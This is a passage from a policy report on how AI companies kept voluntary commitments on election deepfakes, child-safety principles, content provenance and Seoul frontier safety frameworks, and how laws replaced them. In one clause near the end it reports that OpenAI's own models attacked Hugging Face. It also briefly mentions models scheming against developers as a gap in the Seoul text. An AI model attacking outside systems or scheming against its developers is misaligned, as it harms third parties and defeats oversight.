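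About 85% of the 27 companies gave Warner some information, but only 12 answered the Brennan Center. Across the three chances to respond, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments. Six companies answered every time: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Some answers contained little detail. X, for example, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific action.

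These ratings reflect companies' reporting more than their conduct. In the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the appendix to the assessment, 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report. Wording also affected the ratings. Google earned the top rating for public education when it told Warner about its election information panels and a €25 million contribution, but only a partial rating when it wrote more generally about the same subject for the accord's website. Still, the companies had promised transparency, so those that sent no report broke at least that commitment.

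The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-made disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024. This does not show that the accord worked, since deceptive content might have had little effect even without it.

#### After the accord expired

The signatories had promised to act only "through 2024", so stopping after that broke no promise, though elections and deepfakes continued. The Munich Security Conference held a round table on the accord in February 2025, but companies prepared for the American midterm elections of November 2026 mainly through separate plans. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found in June that no other major platform had published a statement on generative AI in that year's elections. OpenAI also seemed to have become more open to some campaign uses, although its formal policy still banned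 political campaigning.

OpenAI and Anthropic later set up "war rooms" to look for misuse. OpenAI's opened on 29 October, five days before the vote, and involved scores of people, according to Myers. OpenAI was putting more effort into elections than it had in 2024, when the accord was in force. But its chatbot had also grown to a billion users, five times as many as in 2024, and its models had become much more powerful, so it had strong reasons to increase its efforts even without an agreement.

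In March 2026, Warner asked 17 AI and social media companies to attach provenance marks to AI-made media, check uploads for those marks and share detection tools. Warner (2026) called voluntary efforts such as the Munich accord "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media before the midterms. By October, he was telling reporters that 25 technology companies had "hugely failed" to keep a promise to take down or clearly label election fakes, according to *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises* (Belmore, 2026). If he meant the Munich accord, he overstated what the companies had promised, because the accord required neither removal nor labels and had expired 22 months earlier. Warner was also running for re-election. Still, his complaint shows how a vague accord can mislead people, because a senator who had followed it from the beginning expected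 more than the companies had agreed to do.

No comprehensive federal law replaced the accord in the United States. Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* reports that OpenAI backed new legislation on AI in elections, but Bernard notes that the two bills it supported seemed to place no burden on the companies whose models make deceptive media. State laws vary. *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026) reports that federal judges had struck down deepfake laws in Montana, California and Hawaii by September 2026, but this is a secondary account that needs checking against the rulings. American law strongly protects political speech, so legislators may find this promise harder to write into law than most.

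### The child-safety principles

Almost nobody defends AI-made child sexual abuse material, so companies could agree on the aim of preventing it more easily than they could agree on political content. In April 2024, ten companies adopted principles that two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, had developed with some of them. Thorn builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human works on responsible technology. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI (Polgar, 2024, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July.

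The principles cover three stages in the life of a model.

| Stage | Main promises |
|---|---|
| Training | Keep abuse material out of training data, test models for their ability to produce it, and build in ways to trace AI-made content |
| Release | Release models only after checking them for child-safety risks, and block abusive requests and outputs |
| Maintenance | Remove abuse material from platforms, stop services from spreading access to harmful tools, and invest in research |

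The training stage matters because an image model can combine things it learned separately. A model trained on ordinary photographs of children and on adult pornography might produce abuse images even if its data contained none. The companies therefore also agreed to address the risk of training a model on both kinds of picture. People who download an open model can remove a filter added at release more easily than they can teach the model something it never learned.

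#### Progress reports

The companies promised to publish their progress. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended reporting every three months, but only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed, according to Portnoff, who wrote Thorn's quarterly reports. The other eight, including all the largest developers, chose to report once a year, so their first reports came much later than those of companies with far fewer staff.

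Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) covers the year to April 2025. Thorn gave companies two ways to meet the transparency promise, and some used public reports they already produced. This saved them work and protected confidential details, but it makes their progress harder to compare. A company's existing report might count the abuse images found across all its services without showing how many came from its AI models or whether the number had fallen since it signed.

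Thorn published the results in October 2025 and called them real wins in *Safety by Design* (2025). Thorn had launched the initiative with All Tech Is Human, so it had an interest in showing that the initiative worked, and it relied on companies to share their own progress. An independent audit would be difficult because making abuse material is a crime even for a tester, so auditors could not simply ask a model for it and count how often the model produced it.

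Some of the promised work predated the principles. Meta (2024) was already red-teaming its models for child exploitation when it signed, and it promised to apply the principles only "as appropriate". Developers not on Thorn's list of signatories have since followed the principles too. In May 2026, the video-generation company Runway called them an industry standard and described its own approach as closely aligned with them (McDowell, 2026, *Our Approach to Child Safety*). This suggests that the principles had some influence beyond the signatories, although Runway might have taken similar precautions anyway.

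In November 2026 three Democratic senators asked Apple, Google and Meta why they had failed to enforce their own rules against apps that make sexual images of women and children without consent (Eslinger, 2026, *Tech Giants In Senators' Crosshairs Over 'Nudify' Apps Surge*). The senators' letters are accusations, but they concern a specific maintenance promise that Google and Meta had both made, to stop their services from spreading access to harmful tools.

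The law already covers much of this field. American companies must report child sexual abuse material they find on their services, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process. The act makes part of the maintenance stage a legal requirement, but it has no rules on how developers choose training data or test models before release, so the principles add most at those two stages.

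### Content provenance

Both agreements and the White House labelling pledge of 2023 mention provenance, the record of where a piece of media came from and how people have changed it. Developers mainly indicate provenance by attaching a signed record to a file or hiding a signal in the content itself.

#### How a C2PA credential works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the main standard for signed records of a file's origin. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded it in 2021, and Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon later joined its steering committee.

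Suppose someone asks an AI tool for a picture of a flooded polling station. The tool first records details such as its own name, the time and the fact that AI made the picture. It also calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from the image data. Changing a single pixel would produce a different hash.

The tool then combines the hash and the facts into one record and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the tool's maker should hold. A certificate from an outside authority confirms whose key it is. The tool usually stores the record, signature and certificate in the image file's metadata. This package's public name is Content Credentials.

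When a platform receives the file, its software can recalculate the hash. If the result matches the recorded hash, nobody has changed the picture since the tool signed it. The software also checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities. If all these checks pass, the platform can tell viewers that the picture came from an AI tool. An editing program that supports the standard adds a new signed record linked to the old one, so viewers can follow the changes.

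A credential is much easier to lose than to create. A screenshot makes a new file without the record, many platforms discard metadata when they compress uploads, and anyone can delete it deliberately. A fake that has lost its credential looks like the many real photographs that never had one, so viewers cannot conclude anything from a missing credential. Even a valid credential proves only who signed the record and that the file has not changed since, not that the scene is real.

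#### How a watermark differs

A watermark is part of the picture, sound or video. Google's SynthID, for example, changes an image's pixels slightly, in a pattern that people cannot see but detection software can recognise. A screenshot usually copies enough of the pattern for the software to find it. Heavy editing or a deliberate attack can remove the watermark.

Watermarks carry much less information than credentials and cannot show a full editing history. Detection is statistical, so a detector will sometimes miss a watermark or report one that is not there, and it usually recognises only the watermarks it was built for. The two methods therefore work best together. OpenAI uses both C2PA metadata and SynthID, and offers a public tool that checks images for them, but Bernard reports that the company concedes people can strip both signals. Neither method helps if someone makes a fake with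 a tool that applies no marks.

#### The synthetic media framework

A mark is useful only if the next company in the chain keeps it and shows it to people. The Partnership on AI tried to divide this work in its framework on synthetic media, published in February 2023 with ten supporters, including Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok. The framework has separate recommendations for companies that build the tools, people who create content with them, and platforms or publishers that distribute the content.

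The framework also distinguishes between direct disclosure, which a viewer can see or hear (such as a label or a spoken notice), and indirect disclosure, which software can read (such as a credential or a watermark). A toolmaker can add the indirect signal, but the platform usually has to turn it into a label. Supporters agreed to contribute case studies of how they applied the framework. These give outsiders examples to examine, but not a complete record of any company's conduct.

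#### Do platforms show the marks?

In October 2025, The Washington Post made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches Content Credentials, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and they had to open the description to see the notice. One video is a small sample, and platforms may have improved since. But the test measured what viewers saw, which none of the companies' progress reports on the election accord had done.

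The result fits the companies' incentives. A developer can attach a credential automatically at little cost and show that it acted responsibly. A platform has to process marks from many different tools, and users blame it when a label is wrong. Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" in 2024 after photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. Platforms can avoid such complaints by showing users less of this information, but then few people benefit from the credentials developers attach.

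Law has begun to replace these promises. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-made content in a form that software can read, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Mills reports that these duties began to apply in August 2026, as originally scheduled. A California law, as amended in 2025, required large providers of generative AI to start adding hidden marks and offering a free detection tool in the same month. From January 2027, it is also due to require large platforms to show users the provenance data they find and to forbid them from knowingly removing it.

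## The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

The signatories of the election accord promised to tell the public what they were doing, but set no date or format. Three months later, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers made a more definite promise. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It is easy to check whether a company has published its framework, but much harder to tell whether the framework would ever stop the company from releasing a model it wanted to release.

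### What the companies promised

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names the first signatories. Nine of them had already signed the White House pledges: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, China's Zhipu.ai, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the British government added Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai to the list, as MLex (2025) reported.

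According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards
- explain how its safeguards would keep risks below those thresholds
- set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold
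- follow these procedures and give staff the responsibility and resources to do so
- tell the public how it was carrying out the commitments and what part outsiders played, if any

At Seoul, companies agreed to set risk thresholds in advance and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The White House pledges had no such rule.

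But each company chose its own thresholds. It was supposed to explain its choice, give examples of intolerable situations and take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". It could still set a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. The commitments also covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so a company that was behind could argue that none of its models were affected, although it still had to publish a framework. Companies could keep sensitive commercial information private, and they could change their approach later if they published their reasons.

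*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the text perhaps the best possible commitment short of every company adopting the same specific policy. Its writer regretted, however, that the text did not mention models that scheme against their developers or the dangers of models that a company uses only internally.

### How a framework works

A safety framework sets out how a developer will act on test results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes the usual steps. The developer works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defines the capability that would make this possible, and tests its models for it. If a model has that capability, the developer must add safeguards, or stop if it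 cannot make them strong enough.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies these steps to biological weapons. The danger is that a model could help someone with only basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives such a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021.

One way to test for this is an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with the model than without it. Suppose testers give 40 science graduates a harmless laboratory task that calls for similar skills. Half can use only ordinary reference material, and the other half can also use the model. If four people succeed without the model and 11 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate from 20% to 55%. OpenAI must then decide whether that help is meaningful, because its definition gives no number. The testers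 also have to bring out everything the model can do. If it refuses half the questions, the trial will understate how much it could help someone who knows how to get around the refusals.

Before releasing a model that reaches High, OpenAI must put in place safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. These might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and watching for suspicious accounts. OpenAI must also protect the weights during development, since a thief could run the model without these safeguards. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the laboratory work without human intervention. At that level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development too, even if it has no plans to release the model.

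Companies define similar thresholds in different ways. The table compares the lower biological thresholds of three developers as they stood in December 2025.

| Developer | Who receives help | Effect of the help | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help to make or obtain and use a weapon | None in the definition |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | Meaningful help to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
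| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a company's threshold. If each new generation of models raises a novice's chance of success by five percentage points, the fourth generation adds 20 points compared with 2021 but only five compared with the models already on sale. Under the second comparison, no company might ever cross its threshold, even as the total danger grew. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoided this problem by using a fixed baseline. Meta's thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which arguably allows Meta to release a dangerous model once a competitor has released a similar one.

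### Who published a framework

METR keeps an index of the published frameworks. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 companies, including xAI, which had published only a draft. METR (2025) counted Nvidia as the twelfth later that month. In December 2025, METR listed the same 12 companies, and xAI had published a final version by then.

| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
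|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published after Seoul, by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Published a draft, then a final version | xAI |
| Joined METR's list later in March 2025 | Nvidia |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| Had published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

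The seven companies in the second row appear to have met the deadline, though some only just. Meta, for example, published its framework the week before the summit. Nvidia was probably late, but it had signed only days before the deadline, whereas Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were among the original signatories and had almost nine months to write a framework.

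IBM summarised its existing AI governance without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, for a total of eight among the 20 signatories. By its count, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

The evidence conflicts on whether Zhipu (now called Z.ai) has published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), released in November, lists the company as having published one and putting it into practice. A month later, METR did not list a framework for the company. Some entries in the institute's table rely on companies' survey answers, and Z.ai may have counted a document that METR did not consider a safety framework.

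Some companies that published something still did not fully comply. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, graded the 16 original signatories just after the Paris summit and found that ten had not fully kept the promise. The ten included Meta and xAI as well as companies that had published nothing. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. Six companies received an F, which matches the number of original signatories without a framework on METR's list.

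Companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty, and the summit put little pressure on them. Wilhelm (2025) writes in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* that the rhetoric in Paris emphasised the benefits of AI over its risks, which left the future of the commitments in doubt.

### Did Seoul cause companies to write frameworks?

The three best-known frameworks are older than the commitments. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, says the commitments drew inspiration from all three.

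The promise to publish therefore had no immediate effect on Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's case is less clear. It published its framework before the summit but must have known about the planned commitments, so the summit may have affected its timing.

The change among the other signatories is much larger. Three companies had frameworks when the summit began, and 12 had them by the end of the following March. Magic's framework can't be an effect of signing, because Magic published it in 2024 and signed in February 2025. But several others published theirs shortly before the deadline, after more than a year of not following Anthropic's example. This is stronger evidence of an effect than there is for any of the White House pledges.

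Some of these companies would probably have written a framework eventually. Amazon and Meta, for example, already had a reason to do so as new members of the Frontier Model Forum. The European Union was also drafting a code of practice for general-purpose models. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that the second draft included a commitment to adopt a safety framework and make it available to the EU's AI Office. A company that expected to sign the code would have needed a framework within months anyway. The Seoul commitments probably led companies to write their frameworks sooner. Companies were also asked to show the public what the draft code required them to show only to a regulator. The commitments may have had the greatest effect on companies such as Naver and G42, which do less business in Europe.

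### What the frameworks left out

METR's comparison found that all 12 companies described safeguards for releasing a model, and 11 described how they would protect model weights. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, but only six did both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere did neither, and its framework dealt mostly with harms such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, although the companies had promised a framework "focused on severe risks".

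Nine of the 12 frameworks had capability thresholds. The other three did not necessarily break the Seoul promise, because the text also allowed thresholds based on estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. The text did require that someone could assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, and many frameworks are weak on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that companies often defined thresholds with words like "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no measurable conditions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

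Stelling and her co-authors at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are more demanding than the Seoul text, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its promise. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the low scores do not show that the standard was unreachable.

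The researchers found the promise to stop especially vague. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development and did not make clear who had the final decision. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A promise to stop is unreliable if the person who decides whether to stop is also responsible for launching the product on time.

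One reasonable defence of vague wording is that developers were writing rules for capabilities that did not exist yet, and a precise rule can turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's framework had gone through nine versions by November 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and some companies' revisions weakened earlier promises. But a company can admit uncertainty and still commit to a procedure, for example by naming who decides, who can veto the decision and what evidence they must see.

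*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that it was often unclear whether staff followed their company's framework, and proposed that companies hire outsiders to check. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to do so. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

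### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba Cloud had signed the Seoul commitments by November 2025. But in December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strong similarities to the Seoul text, including promises to red-team models for severe threats and to be more open about frontier systems.

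The two texts differ on what happens when a risk becomes too great. The Chinese companies promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risks throughout a model's development and use. The Seoul signatories had to say when a risk was intolerable and what they would do then. A baseline can be either a limit of this kind or a minimum standard that a model has to meet before the company moves on to the next task. Outsiders would need to know which one a company meant before they could hold it to its baseline.

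The Chinese commitments still matter because they include DeepSeek, one of the country's leading developers. They also show that companies in both countries could accept similar language on severe risks when, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, their governments had made little progress on an agreement. The similar language is evidence that the companies share aims, but it does not show that they follow the same practices. MiniMax and 01.ai, for example, signed the Seoul text two months later and had still not published frameworks at the end of 2025.

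### From promise to legal duty

Lawmakers in Europe and three American states have since turned parts of the Seoul promise into law. The laws require companies to write and publish safety plans, and increasingly to follow them, but mostly let companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing the 2025 Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the act. Signatories give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

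The code is more precise than the Seoul text about thresholds. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company whose model has just passed a biological threshold therefore needs a higher one, so that it plans for the next danger before a model poses it. The code also requires signatories to determine that a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they proceed with it. Of these rules, this one is closest to the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy, although the company makes the judgement itself.

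#### California

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds that they must review the framework every year and publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model before releasing it. They also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, which the Seoul text did not specifically address.

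According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill set no particular standards, but required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage risks that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. How strict the duty is therefore depends on what each company writes in its framework. Suppose one developer commits not to release a model above a certain threshold until outside experts have tested it, while another writes that it may consider such a test. Both then release a dangerous model without one. The first could face a penalty of up to $1 million, while the second has probably broken no rule. Stelling and her co-authors also point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

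This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, though perhaps not a very strong one. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to be covered, and a public finding that it broke its own safety rules could cost it more.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out the law, defends letting companies design their own safeguards. The companies hold much of the technical knowledge, and the law requires them to produce evidence that government bodies can check and use to write better rules later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is convincing for the choice of safeguards, where methods are still improving, but weaker for deciding how many deaths a company may risk, because that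 does not depend on technical knowledge alone.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, and Illinois' SB 315, signed in July 2026, also require frameworks and incident reports. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, auditors will check every year from 2028 whether developers follow their frameworks, and the state will receive the full reports and the public will see redacted summaries. From 2027, developers may not make materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

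The state laws apply to any covered developer whose models people can use in those states, so they affect almost every major frontier company. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI released a new Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, and designed it to meet the requirements of all three states. The content of such frameworks now reflects legal requirements at least as much as the Seoul promise. But the laws' revenue threshold excludes smaller signatories, for which the voluntary promise may still be the only commitment.

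| Promise made at Seoul | Position in law by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | A duty for large developers in California; New York follows in 2027 and Illinois in 2028. Signatories of the EU code submit theirs to the AI Office |
| Set thresholds for severe risks | California requires a description of them, and the EU code requires measurable tiers, but neither sets the level of risk |
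| Follow the framework | A duty in California, with fines |
| Report on risks and safeguards | A duty in California before the release of a new frontier model |
| Explain the part outsiders play | Illinois requires yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| Stop if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | No general duty in the three states; signatories of the EU code judge for themselves whether risks are acceptable |

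California may go further. In November 2026 its Government Operations Agency recommended that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes proposals that would require companies to have a tested way to shut down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input. A government could then make the decision to stop, which the Seoul promises left to the companies' own judgement.

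## The 2025 change in US federal policy

California, New York and Illinois passed their laws on frontier models after federal policy had changed. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's AI order. His administration refused to sign the Paris summit's joint statement in February, and in June it renamed the US AI Safety Institute and changed its mission. Developers still gave government testers early access to their models, and the number with agreements to do so rose from two at the end of 2024 to five by May 2026.

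### How far cooperation relied on government by late 2024

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments agreed to take a role in testing frontier models. The session on testing included ten countries, the European Union and developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. According to the chair's summary, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed that it was important to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. Each government would make sure outsiders tested the frontier models developed in its own country, before and after release. It would also plan to share the results with other countries where people would use the model, if it could do so safely. In a press notice, the UK Government (2023) described this as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely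 to the companies.

The summary did not specify which models companies would hand over, how long testers would have, or what should happen if a test went badly.

OpenAI and Anthropic settled some of these details in August 2024, when each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute would receive major new models before and after their release. It also planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

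Other developers were connected to the institute more loosely, through its consortium. SiliconANGLE's *US AI Safety Institute will have access to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2024) describes the consortium as a group of companies and experts working with the institute on safety guidelines and good practice. All 16 signatories of the 2023 White House pledges belonged to it, but membership did not by itself give testers access to a company's models.

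These arrangements depended heavily on who was president. NIST tied its evaluations to Biden's executive order and to the pledges companies had made to his administration. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it without Congress's approval.

After Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked the 16 signatories whether they would keep their pledges. According to its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, only Inflection AI, Scale AI and Nvidia gave a fairly direct yes. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent more general statements, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The article quotes no reply from the other seven. Silence is weak evidence that a company planned to drop its pledges, since the company might have kept quiet to avoid annoying the new administration.

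### The reversal, January to June 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The revocation ended that requirement. It also ended an instruction to NIST to advise companies on finding and correcting flaws such as bias, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Soon afterwards, Trump told federal agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias".

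Like the 2023 pledges, the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the revocation.

Three weeks later, France hosted the Paris summit, which was the deadline for the Seoul safety frameworks. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government objected that the statement was too vague about global governance and national security. The statement was an agreement between governments, so the American refusal did not release any company from its promises. But companies now had less reason to expect the US government to press them to keep the promises they had made at earlier summits.

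British policy was also changing. Within days of the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported the renaming and an agreement for Anthropic to help transform public services.

In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security. Yet he kept the center inside NIST and told it to make voluntary testing agreements with developers. Its tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement's list of tasks mentions neither the societal risks discussed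 at Bletchley nor the consortium.

Lutnick also gave the center the new tasks of assessing foreign rivals' AI systems, for example by looking for hidden backdoors, and tracking international competition in AI. The center would also help protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes a comment that welcomed the institute continuing its "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The comment is right about the tests, which continued. Carvao's concern applies more to what the center does with the results, because an agency that has to defend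 American companies against foreign regulation has less reason to publish findings that a foreign regulator could use.

### What stopped, what continued and what moved elsewhere

| Arrangement in late 2024 | What happened | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report safety tests to the federal government | Stopped in January 2025 | No general federal law has replaced it |
| Government testing for societal risks, as discussed at Bletchley | Left out of the center's tasks in June 2025 | The center concentrates on national security |
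| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Continued under the center's new name | Both renegotiated; three more developers have joined |
| White House pledges of 2023 | Continued, without the administration that had requested them | Companies decide how and whether to report on them |
| Plans for binding federal rules on frontier models | Moved largely to states and Europe | State laws and the EU's AI Act require safety frameworks or similar documents |
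| Outside checks on developers' safety work | Moved partly to private bodies | Companies are choosing evaluators and planning a standards body |

Not everything in the last two rows resulted from the American reversal. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, while Biden was still president. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) described the companies' plans for private checks in September 2026, 20 months after the revocation and soon after OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face. That attack explains the plans at least as well as the lack of federal rules does.

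Some companies welcomed what remained of the federal programme. After the administration published an AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised the plan's focus on safety testing but also asked for transparency standards for AI development. These standards would have required companies to disclose more to the public, whereas companies can keep much of what they show government testers confidential.

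### The missing pledges on Anthropic's website

In early March 2025, The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 White House pledges from its Transparency Hub, a web page for tracking the company's voluntary commitments. The deleted text included promises to share information about managing risks and to research bias and discrimination. It had disappeared six weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, so it was natural to suspect political caution.

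Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the removal was unintentional and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he wrote, according to People of Color in Tech. Anthropic had declined to comment to FedScoop a few months earlier.

The later versions of the page mostly support Clark. An August 2025 copy of the hub (Anthropic, 2025) lists the White House pledges fourth among eight sets of commitments and mentions continuing research on discriminatory outputs, one of the subjects in the deleted text. In March, Anthropic had also left its pledges on image-based sexual abuse on the page, although it had made those to the Biden White House too. A company that wanted to hide its links with Biden would probably have removed both sets of pledges.

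The August page shows that Anthropic still accepted the 2023 White House pledges, but not what it was doing to keep each one, although showing this was the page's original purpose. Each section describes some of Anthropic's practices and names the commitments they relate to, such as the Seoul commitments or the G7 code, but none names the White House pledges. The sections in the July 2026 update do not name them either. Anthropic writes in both versions that its commitments overlap considerably, so it may have thought that naming the others was enough.

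On this evidence, the deletion was a lapse in reporting more than in conduct. But Clark's statement and the hub are both Anthropic's own accounts, so neither is independent confirmation that its practices stayed the same.

### Did the reversal or competition weaken the promises?

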